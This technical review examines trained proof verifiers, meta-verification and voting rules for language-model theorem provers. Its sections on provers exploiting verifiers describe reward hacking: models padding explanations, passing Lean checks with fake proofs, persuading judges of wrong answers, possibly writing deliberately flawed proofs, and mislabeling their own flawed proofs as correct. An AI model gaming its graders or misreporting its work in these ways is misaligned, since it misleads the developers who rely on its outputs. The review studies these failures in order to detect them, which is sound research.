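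They solved this by using each flawed picture twice, once as an exercise in judging and once in finding the error. Dropping the verdict reward altogether doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their model's picks began to contradict its reasons.

### From 94 proofs to a benchmark

Kong and colleagues used their finished verifier to grade new proofs of 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at doctoral-exam level. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0% and 40.0%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5% and 2.2%.

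The verifier's error rates should make it possible to correct these scores. If a share $p$ of a model's proofs are valid, the verifier should accept a share

$$s = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR}).$$

With a TPR of 79.4% and a TNR of 85.0%, GPT-5.5's 64.5% pass rate would correspond to a true share of valid proofs of about 77%. But the same formula fails for gpt-oss-120b. A verifier that wrongly accepts 15% of invalid proofs should have passed six or seven of that model's 45 doctoral-level proofs even if all of them were wrong, but it passed only one.

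This is probably because the 94 test proofs came from a set chosen to be hard to judge, while many of gpt-oss-120b's failures were easy to spot. The verifier's true error rates therefore depend on which prover wrote the proofs, and a prover that learns to write more plausible proofs will raise them.

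## Using the two layers to label new proofs and train a prover

As a prover improves, its mistakes become subtler, so its verifier has to keep learning. In each round, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier, then trained a copy of it to write proofs. They started the next round's verifier from a model fine-tuned on good examples of both verifying and writing proofs. Training that verifier also required scores for the new proofs, which were harder to grade than the old ones.

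### Labels without mathematicians

For the last two rounds, DeepSeek replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure. It has three settings, $n$, $m$ and $k$:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the model writes $m$ meta-verifications. The critique counts as confirmed if most of them uphold its findings.
3. Among the critiques that give the proof its lowest score, if at least $k$ are confirmed, that score becomes the label.
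4. If no critique of the proof has a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or drops out of the data.

Suppose that ten of sixteen critiques give a proof a score of 1, four give it 0.5 and two give it 0. With $k = 1$, the label is 0 if the meta-verifier confirms either of the critiques that gave 0. If it rejects both but confirms one of the critiques that gave 0.5, the proof gets no label. DeepSeek used no human labels in the last two rounds, so it presumably discarded such proofs. That loses some useful examples, since proofs on which the verifier's critiques disagree are often the ones it most needs to learn from.

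Shao and colleagues do not give their values of $n$, $m$ and $k$. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the second layer matters here. Let $n = 16$, $m = 3$ and $k = 1$. Assume that every critique and every meta-verification makes its mistakes independently, and that each proof is either valid or flawed.

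If the verifier invents a fault in a valid proof 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of sixteen critiques does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81.5\%.$$

Without a second layer, asking for more critiques would therefore ruin most of the valid proofs. Now suppose that each meta-verification wrongly confirms a false fault 10% of the time. The chance that at least two of three do so is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. Each critique then has a $0.1 \times 0.028 = 0.0028$ chance of producing a confirmed false fault, and the share of valid proofs with a wrong label falls to

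$$1 - (1 - 0.0028)^{16} \approx 4.4\%.$$

For flawed proofs, suppose that a critique finds a real flaw only 20% of the time and that each meta-verification confirms a real flaw 90% of the time. A majority of three confirms it 97.2% of the time, so the procedure catches

$$1 - (1 - 0.2 \times 0.972)^{16} \approx 96.9\%$$

of flawed proofs. Without the second layer it would have caught 97.2%, so the meta-verifier removes nearly all the false alarms at almost no cost in missed flaws.

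The table applies these rates to 1,000 new proofs, of which 200 are valid.

| Procedure | Valid, labeled valid | Valid, labeled flawed | Flawed, labeled flawed | Flawed, labeled valid | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported fault counts | 37 | 163 | 777 | 23 | 0 |
| Meta-verification, $k = 1$ | 191 | 9 | 775 | 25 | 0 |
| Meta-verification, $k = 2$ | 191 | 0 | 678 | 25 | 106 |

In the first row, only 60 of the 1,000 proofs get a "valid" label, and 38% of those labels are wrong. With meta-verification, 216 proofs get that label, and 12% of the labels are wrong. The larger number of valid examples also matters, because a shortage of them made Kong and colleagues' verifier too strict.

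Raising $k$ to 2 leaves almost no valid proofs labeled "flawed", but it loses 106 labels. It doesn't correct the 25 flawed proofs labeled "valid", because no critique of those proofs identified a fault that was confirmed.

### When the mistakes are shared

The example depends heavily on the three meta-verifications being independent. If they always agree about a false fault, a majority vote is no better than a single check, and the share of valid proofs that are mislabeled rises from 4.4% to 14.9%.

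Shared blind spots are worse. Suppose the verifier still finds 20% of flaws per critique on average, but finds 40% in half of the flawed proofs and none in the other half. The procedure now catches 50% of flawed proofs instead of 97%. Of the 800 flawed proofs in the table, 400 would get a "valid" label, and about two-thirds of all "valid" labels would be wrong. Using 64 critiques instead of 16 wouldn't catch these 400 proofs, and with $k$ still at 1 it would raise the number of false alarms.

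The verifier would then train on those wrong labels, so a blind spot could become harder to remove with each round.

DeepSeek's setup makes shared mistakes likely, since one model does both verification and meta-verification, and the prover starts as a copy of it. Moshkov and colleagues found shared mistakes among three related NVIDIA models. Each of two flawed proofs got full marks in all 24 judgments, eight from each model. One had only a minor formal slip, but the other reached a wrong answer that an explicit counterexample refutes. If each judgment had an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 24 about 0.5% of the time.

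### Rewarding the prover for an honest self-review

DeepSeek's prover had a habit of calling its own flawed proofs correct. To change this, Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof with a review in the same format as a verifier's critique, and made the review part of its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$ are computed for the self-review as they were for the verifier's critiques, except that the verifier's score replaces the expert's. The prompt also gives the prover the grading rubric that the verifier uses.

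| Verifier's score for the proof | The prover's self-review | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts the proof | 1 |
| 1 | Gives it 0 for an invented fault | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Reports the real minor error and gives it 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Accepts the proof | 0.50 |
| 0 | Reports the real flaw and gives it 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Gives it 0 for an invented fault | 0 |
| 0 | Accepts the proof | 0 |

A prover receives a reward of 0.24 if it marks its failed proof as wrong, and zero if it marks that proof as correct. A correct proof receives far more than either, so the prover usually does best by finding and fixing flaws before submitting its answer.

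The formula also gives the prover a sensible threshold for reporting a suspected flaw. Suppose the prover suspects one step of a proof. The proof is valid with probability $q$, and otherwise it deserves a score of 0 because of that step. Accepting the proof earns $q$ on average. Reporting the flaw earns $0.76q + 0.24(1-q)$, which is higher whenever $q$ is below one half. Changing the two weights would change how much the prover gains from an accurate self-review, but not the break-even point.

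On very hard problems, the reward may also encourage the prover to write a deliberately flawed proof. If its best attempt has a 10% chance of being valid and it can't tell where the flaw would be, claiming the proof is valid earns 0.1 on average, while writing a proof with an obvious gap and pointing out the gap earns 0.24. Shao and colleagues do not report that their prover did this, and the prompt asks for the best solution the model can give, but the reward alone does not rule it out.

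Moshkov and colleagues largely followed this reward when training one of the models for NVIDIA's 2026 olympiad system, but they put all of the weight on the proof and none on the self-review. They don't explain the choice or compare the two versions. Their system ran separate verification passes on every proof, so the prover's ability to judge its own work mattered less. The system's gold medal shows that training a strong prover doesn't require the self-review reward, although the reward might still have helped.

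### Who graded the results

The system's own verifier graded the proofs for some of DeepSeek's results, and mathematicians graded them for the others. IMO-ProofBench, in the last row of the table, has 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. Its two scores are the expert grades listed in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a smaller NVIDIA model.

| Test | Method | Result | Graded by |
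|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house contest problems | Single attempts | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | Up to eight attempts in a row | Average score rose substantially with more attempts | DeepSeek's verifier |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Large search | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points | Experts |
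| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Large search | 4 of 6 solved and part of another, 73.8% of points | Experts |
| Putnam competition 2024 | Large search | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | Large search | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |

The first two rows are weak evidence. DeepSeek had trained its prover to score well with this verifier, and OpenAI and Google had not, so the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini favors DeepSeek. In the second test, the prover revised each proof until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. Shao and colleagues ran 32 such sequences for each problem and picked the final proof with the best self-assigned score. The verifier scored these picks well above the average, so the prover's scores agreed with the verifier's, but the self-review reward had trained the prover to agree.

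The expert grades are much better evidence that the prover improved. DeepSeek chose the graders, who were not contest officials, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a language model to regrade the same IMO-ProofBench proofs and got similar scores, 99.5% and 57.7%.

All the expert-graded results came from a very large search. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critiques of each. In every round, the search takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring critiques that report faults. The prover then revises the proof in each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The search stops after sixteen rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks.

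Much of the performance of DeepSeek's model comes from the search. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) tested the model without it and reported a score of 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench, compared with 80.2% with the search. Part of the gap could come from the grading, since experts graded the proofs written with the search and Gemini 3 Pro graded those written without it.

According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of all fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the prover usually identified the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. This is indirect evidence that the verifier rarely invented faults in the final proofs. If it had invented a fault 10% of the time, as in the worked example, a valid proof would have passed 64 independent checks about once in 800 tries. At 1%, it would have passed about half the time. But the search favors proofs in which the verifier happens not to invent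 faults, so it could invent them more often in ordinary valid proofs.

None of these results shows how much the meta-verifier contributed. It affected the verifier's reward, the automatic labels and the prover's reward, and DeepSeek did not train a prover without it for comparison.

Other developers can use the finished verifier to train their own provers. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's model to score proofs during one stage of training SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter prover. SU-01's score on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1% during that stage, while its score on the basic half barely changed. We can't attribute the whole gain to the verifier, because the same stage also trained SU-01 to repair failed proofs and repeatedly showed it rare successes.

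### Does the prover act on a critique?

An accurate critique doesn't improve a proof unless the prover uses it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing models that solve and review olympiad problems. The 4,181 problems had final answers, so the experiment did not involve grading proofs. In one setup, a separate reviewer sent comments to the solver. In the other, three models discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

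| Measure | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers left alone after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more accurate, but the solver usually ignored it. The last two rows show that models that follow useful critiques also follow false ones, so a meta-verifier that filters out hallucinated faults should be more useful to a prover that follows the critiques it receives.

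Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique reduced the share of useful critiques that changed the answer to 17.5%, apparently because the solver could acknowledge a problem without fixing it. Placing the critique directly in the solver's working context raised the final solve rate to 86.3%, although the solver still acted on useful critiques less often than in the original setup.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers nearly ideal feedback, written by a model that had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution. After up to ten attempts at problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, even the best solvers were 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because solvers failed to use good feedback, not because the feedback was bad. Specific feedback still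 helped Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 73.3% of these problems with it, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. These models are now old, and they lacked the self-review training that DeepSeek's prover had.

Repeated checking and revision help with proofs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that the score of NVIDIA's smaller model on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 40.7% in the first round to 53.4% in the fifth. But each round also gives the prover more attempts, which could explain part of the gain.

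Qu and colleagues have some evidence that a prover can gain about as much from extra attempts as from detailed critiques, though it uses somewhat more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Their small prover, QED-Nano, scored 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench in one pass. With DeepSeek's method of checking and revising proofs, it scored 54.0% and used about 17 times as many tokens. With a method that combined several earlier attempts instead of relying on detailed critiques, it scored 56.9% and used about 22 times as many tokens as in one pass.

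### Provers that exploit their verifiers

The self-review reward does not protect against a prover that learns to exploit its verifier's mistakes. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a prover that accepts its own proof earns the full reward of 1, while one that reports the flaw earns only 0.76 because its score disagrees with the verifier's. The meta-verifier doesn't help either, because a critique that reports no faults contains nothing for it to reject.

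In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The pass rate did not inflate this way in a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead.

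A panel of three models that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 44% before the training and 55% after it. The models came from different developers, and the panel accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. With normal reasoning, accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy was only 8.6 points after training. A prover working on research problems is closer to the low-accuracy case, because most of its attempts fail and the verifier has many wrong proofs it could accept by mistake.

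Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before judging another cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method is harder to apply to proofs because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost nothing in common.

Researchers can rarely measure exploitation exactly, because nobody knows the true quality of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task outside mathematics. A model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute exactly which facts had mattered. One flawed verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant facts. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940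 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Training with a language model as judge did no harm in the same experiment, so a model doesn't always exploit a learned verifier. The risk seems to depend on whether the verifier gives too much credit for something the model can easily do more of. For a proof verifier, that might be confident wording or long, routine algebra around a missing step.

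Even formal checking can have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to write proofs in Lean, reports that the model's pass rate surged around step 80 of training because it had learned to pass the team's checks with fake proofs. The team wrote a program to inspect the structure of each proof, fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80. A developer can't repair a learned verifier this directly, because no single line of code makes it accept a bad argument.

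Li and colleagues describe SU-01's proof reward as more vulnerable to quirks of the judge than a final-answer check, so they replaced malformed or very repetitive responses with a safe fallback before verification. This stops crude tricks but not a well-written false proof.

Replaying rare successes could also make SU-01 train repeatedly on some of the verifier's mistakes. SU-01 stores a proof for replay when exactly one attempt at a problem succeeds. If only 2% of attempts at a hard problem are valid, and the verifier accepts 90% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, the formula for the invalid share of accepted proofs gives about 73%.

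There is also evidence that provers don't inevitably exploit their graders. An experienced evaluator on Qu and colleagues' team read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign that it was exploiting the grader. The evaluator and the grader disagreed substantially on only one problem, where the proof relied on a long calculation with an algebraic error. However, the grader in this check was Gemini 3 Pro, whereas QED-Nano had trained against gpt-oss-20b with a marking scheme for each problem. The check is good evidence that the proofs had improved, but it could have missed features that earned undeserved marks only from the training grader.

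DeepSeek's prover solved five of six olympiad problems under expert grading, which also suggests that it had not mainly learned to exploit its verifier's errors. But the graded proofs were only the best from a large search, so they are weak evidence about the many other proofs that earned high rewards in training. Mathematicians could check those by grading a small random sample of accepted proofs in each round. If the verifier's scores kept rising and the mathematicians' grades did not, the prover would probably be learning to exploit the verifier's errors.

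## Repeated votes from one layer as an alternative

A developer can run an ordinary verifier several times on each proof and combine the verdicts, rather than add a meta-verifier. This requires no graded critiques or second layer of training. The errors it removes depend on how many objections are needed to reject a proof.

### Counting objections

Suppose a verifier objects to a certain flawed proof 30% of the time and to a certain valid proof 2% of the time, and that its errors are independent across repeated passes.

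| Reject the proof if | Flawed proof rejected | Valid proof rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single pass objects | 30% | 2% |
| At least five of nine passes object (majority vote) | 10% | under 0.1% |
| At least two of nine passes object | 80% | 1.3% |
| Any of nine passes objects (unanimity rule) | 96% | 17% |

Majority voting amplifies the verifier's usual verdict. In this example the verifier usually misses the flaw, so voting makes it less likely to catch the flawed proof. Under the unanimity rule, a single objection rejects the proof, whether that pass found a real flaw or hallucinated one. Requiring two objections looks like an excellent compromise only because the example assumes that the passes make independent mistakes.

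Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared majority voting with the unanimity rule on 300 human-graded olympiad solutions. Adding passes barely changed the results under majority voting but kept improving them under the unanimity rule. Huang and colleagues also tried a "progressive" version in which the verifier reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's TNR rose from about 68% to 84%, and its TPR fell from 92% to 86%. Kong and colleagues' eight-pass rule similarly raised TNR and lowered TPR on their 94 test proofs.

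Huang and colleagues then reviewed up to 20 supposedly valid proofs that each model had rejected under the progressive rule.

| Verifier | Real critical error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Hallucinated fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A meta-verifier could have corrected most of the small Qwen model's false rejects, but few of GPT-5's. In nearly half of GPT-5's cases, the model's objection was right and the human grade was wrong. The reviewers were testing their own method and may have been inclined to side with it, but the difference between the models is large.

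The same team used these rules to decide when Gemini 3 Pro should stop revising its proofs of the 2025 olympiad problems. The model scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 when twelve whole-proof passes had to agree, and 22 with the progressive version. These were single runs on six problems, and revision also gave the model more attempts.

### NVIDIA's olympiad system

NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad relied on unanimity. It used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release (GA), one fine-tuned on examples of writing and reviewing proofs (SFT), and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs (RL). Moshkov and colleagues describe the search for each problem:

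1. The three models write 384 proofs, using eight prompts that suggest different strategies.
2. The SFT and RL models each review every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 reviews give it full marks.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and asks all three models for revisions. This produces up to 192 new proofs.
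4. The search stops at the end of a round in which a proof passes, or after eight rounds.
5. If several proofs have passed, all three models grade each of them 16 times from 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

Nothing filters hallucinated faults out of the critiques in step 3, so the prover has to work out which ones to believe.

The system scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6, where the model graders' average scores were too high. The search on both problems continued until the contest deadline, so apparently neither proof had passed all 16 reviews, and the system submitted them only because it had nothing better. The unanimity rule seems to have worked correctly on these two proofs.

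### The audit of 300 proofs

Moshkov and colleagues also compared voting rules on 300 proofs from a trial run on 30 problems. These were all 25 proofs that the system had accepted and 275 that it had not. The reference grades came from a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), not from mathematicians. The published percentages imply that the jury found 123 proofs valid and 177 invalid.

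| Votes needed to accept a proof | Valid accepted (of 123) | Invalid accepted (of 177) | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL, 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT, 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| SFT and RL, 16 of 16 (used at the olympiad) | 23 | 2 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| SFT and RL, 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| SFT and RL, 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
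| All three, 24 of 24 | 21 | 2 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The sample has unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but don't show how often each rule would fail on ordinary proofs.

Adding the RL model's votes to the SFT model's removed six of the eight false accepts but also caused 15 more valid proofs to be rejected. A mixed panel helps only if its members miss different errors, and GA tended to pass the same bad proofs as SFT, so adding the GA model's votes instead would have removed only two false accepts.

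The panel NVIDIA used scores about 31% on balanced F1, compared with 73% for the GA model alone. NVIDIA chose it anyway because the two kinds of error have very different consequences during a search. A false accept ends the search with an invalid proof, and no later stage writes a new one. After a false reject, the proof usually keeps a high average score, so the system can revise it or submit it at the end. In the trial run, the system accepted no proof for five of the 30 problems, but the jury still gave its best proofs of those problems 21 of a possible 35 points.

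False rejects do little harm only if the system keeps the rejected proofs. In another experiment, NVIDIA used three quick votes to choose 32 first-round proofs per problem and discarded the rest. For 44% of the problems that the standard system solved in later rounds, this selection would have discarded the early attempt that eventually became the accepted proof. False rejects also do more harm in training, where the prover would learn to avoid whatever it did in the valid proofs that the panel rejected, so a rule for stopping a search may be a poor source of rewards.

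### Why two objections are hard to interpret

In the example with nine passes, allowing one objection removed nearly all the false rejects and still caught most flaws. In NVIDIA's votes, by contrast, allowing up to two objections out of 16 let in 27 more valid proofs but also 28 more invalid ones.

The models voted against some valid proofs repeatedly and others rarely, and more votes would not fix this. The unanimity rule rejected 81.3% of valid proofs. If every vote had the same independent chance of objecting to a valid proof, that chance would have to be about 10% to produce this rate, and allowing two objections would then have cut false rejects to about 21%. The actual figure was 59.4%, with at least three votes against 73 of the 123 valid proofs.

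A meta-verifier could do something that voting can't for the 55 proofs with one or two objections, because it could read the objections and check whether the faults exist. About half of these proofs are valid, and the vote count is almost no help in telling which. NVIDIA did not test this use of a meta-verifier, but its team looked through some proofs on which verifiers disagreed and found that the lowest score often came with a real gap that the average had hidden. A lone objection is therefore worth checking.

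A meta-verifier would not have caught the two invalid proofs that passed, because both got full marks in all 24 votes and there was no objection to examine. One of them, which a counterexample refutes, relies on the false assumption that rearranging columns doesn't change the problem. Adding the GA model's eight votes didn't catch them either, and it made the panel reject two valid proofs.

### Asking different questions

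A developer can make votes from the same model less alike by varying the instructions for each vote. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (April 2026) did this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*. They began with two common mistakes by small models. Sometimes the model repeated a proof's bad reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself without reporting the gap.

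The team had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b avoid such mistakes. One prompt uses the second mistake by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed repairs. Across twelve prompts, the model found the real error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. To confirm these finds, the team compared the model's explanations with notes written by GPT-5 Mini, which had seen the correct solutions. The team used this form of reference-anchored meta-verification to design the prompts but not to judge new proofs.

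Requiring all twelve of these prompts to accept a proof would reject far too many valid proofs, since the strictest prompt alone rejected 37.3% of them. The final system therefore uses a different set of twelve votes and accepts a proof if at least eight are favorable. Five votes use the same general prompt, and the other seven each have a specific task, such as checking whether the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses.

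On ProofBench, a set of graded contest proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, but they had only one vote each. The prompts were developed using gpt-oss-120b, but other models also improved. On another test set, gpt-oss-120b still wrongly accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at its high setting.

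Part of the gain came from varying the prompts. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times did worse than using varied prompts, even when the team picked the best voting threshold afterwards. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt.

### How much is another vote worth?

If different models make the same mistakes, a large panel may carry little more information than a small one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a language task that did not involve proofs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\rho$, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

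$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

The nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth no more than $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

Voting can also make a model's common mistakes more frequent. It can remove mistakes that vary from one pass to the next, but not those the model makes nearly every time. In tests of step-by-step checking, *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that majority voting lowered one of gpt-oss-20b's scores on perturbed examples from 76.3% to 32.0%. Voting was more useful after fine-tuning had given a model a better way of checking.

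A developer can save money by running extra checks only when they might change the outcome. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges' votes with a separate verification signal. This could not change the majority when five or more judges agreed, but it raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when they split 4–3. Under a unanimity rule, the equivalent cases are proofs with only one or a few objections, so those would be the natural ones to send to a meta-verifier.

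Requiring unanimity also makes software failures more serious. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of Gemini, GPT and Claude verifiers in which the Claude call failed with a technical error. The system recorded the error as a rejection, so it counted three rejections when only two were real. That proof was wrong anyway, but the same error could have caused a valid proof to be rejected. NVIDIA's system has a similar weakness. It accepts a proof only once all 16 reviews have finished with a readable score, so a single failed review can block a valid proof.

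### Giving the verifier a marking scheme

A verifier can gain more from better information than from extra votes. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 model-written solutions to contest problems on a 0 to 7 scale, then tested ways of getting a model to reproduce those scores. Their best system, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median score from five runs.

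| What o3 received | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The problem and proof only | 1.68 |
| + reference solution | 1.33 |
| + marking scheme | 1.07 |
| + both | 0.96 |
| + both, median of five runs | 0.93 |

A typical single run in the five-run test had an error of 0.98, so taking the median improved accuracy only slightly. It mainly made the scores more stable. In a separate test, asking o3 to criticize its own assessment reduced the error from 1.11 to 1.06, and then asking for a final verdict did not reduce it further. This self-criticism resembles a second layer, but o3 had no special training for it.

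The experts had used the same marking schemes as o3, which favors ProofGrader. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its accuracy fell. This may partly explain why Ospanov and colleagues found smaller gains from such material. ProofGrader also still sometimes gave credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but rested on false claims, and sometimes took marks off twice for one flaw. An open research problem usually has no solution from which to write a marking scheme.

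### Votes and a second layer at equal compute

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compares repeated voting with OSVerify, a two-layer verifier. In the voting baseline, gpt-oss-120b judges whole solutions repeatedly, and OSVerify uses the same model for both layers. With about 128,000 tokens per solution and no more than 5% of valid solutions rejected, voting caught 41.4% of invalid solutions to Putnam competition problems, while OSVerify caught 86.2%. Training the model that checks proposed errors raised OSVerify's rate to 94.8%. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not improve the voting baseline.

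These results use the rejection threshold that worked best on the test solutions, which a developer would not know in advance. The team also set thresholds using 100 other valid solutions, again aiming to reject at most 5% of valid ones. Voting then caught none of the 58 invalid solutions, while OSVerify caught 45 and rejected two of 50 valid ones. Voting failed because all 16 votes had gone against at least two of the 100 valid solutions, so even requiring a unanimous vote would have rejected them. Checking individual objections is more useful here because it can discard a mistaken objection that every vote repeats.

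Repeated votes can also help the second layer. On research problems, with no false rejects allowed, raising the number of votes on each proposed error from 10 to 30 increased the share of invalid solutions caught from 38.7% to 56.5%.

OSVerify's advantage may not come entirely from its second layer, because OSVerify also examines a solution in pieces, which Huang and colleagues found useful on its own. A test on Hard2Verify gives a better idea of the second layer's contribution, because it added error checking to a method that already examined proofs block by block. The share of invalid solutions caught rose from 89.6% to 94.4% with a 5% limit on false rejects, and from zero to 92.6% with no false rejects allowed. The second layer therefore seems most valuable when it is very important not to reject a valid proof.

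The token-matched comparison used deliberately weak models, and OSVerify's second model was trained on labels from a model that had access to reference solutions. None of these studies compares a meta-verifier trained on mathematicians' grades, like DeepSeek's, with extra votes at equal compute.

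## Verifiers trained without human grades

Collecting mathematicians' grades is the slowest part of DeepSeek's method, and several teams have instead trained verifiers on labels from known answers, other models or Lean. Each source introduces its own kind of error, which the verifier tends to learn.

### Labels from known answers

A good critique should help the solver on its next attempt. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, built a reward on this idea. Their critic reads an attempted solution, judges whether the answer is right and suggests corrections. If it correctly rejects a wrong answer, the solver makes $m = 8$ new attempts using the suggestions. The critic's reward is

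$$R = \mathbf{1}[\hat{c} = c] + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{c} = c = 0] \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_i = a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here $c$ is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, $\hat{c}$ is the critic's verdict, $y_i$ is the answer from new attempt $i$, $a$ is the known answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part.

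This only works for problems with a checkable answer, because the developer needs $a$ to decide whether the original attempt was right and to count how many new attempts succeeded. For a proof, both steps would require the reliable verifier that the training is meant to produce, so Tang and colleagues removed proof problems from their training data.

An early experiment with critics trained only by imitation led to the second part of the reward. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), such a critic correctly judged 80.6% of a Qwen model's answers, compared with 51.8% when the Qwen model criticized its own answers. But the solver's accuracy after revision was 15.0%, barely above the 14.4% without any critique. The critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, or pointed to an error without explaining how to fix it.

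Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone ($\lambda = 0$) raised the solver's accuracy to 18.5%. Another 300 steps raised it to 21.2% with $\lambda = 1$ and to 19.6% with $\lambda = 0$, so the reward for useful feedback accounted for about 1.6 of the 6.8 points gained in total. With a stronger solver, the final stage added 1.2 points on the same examination but slightly lowered accuracy on two other test sets.

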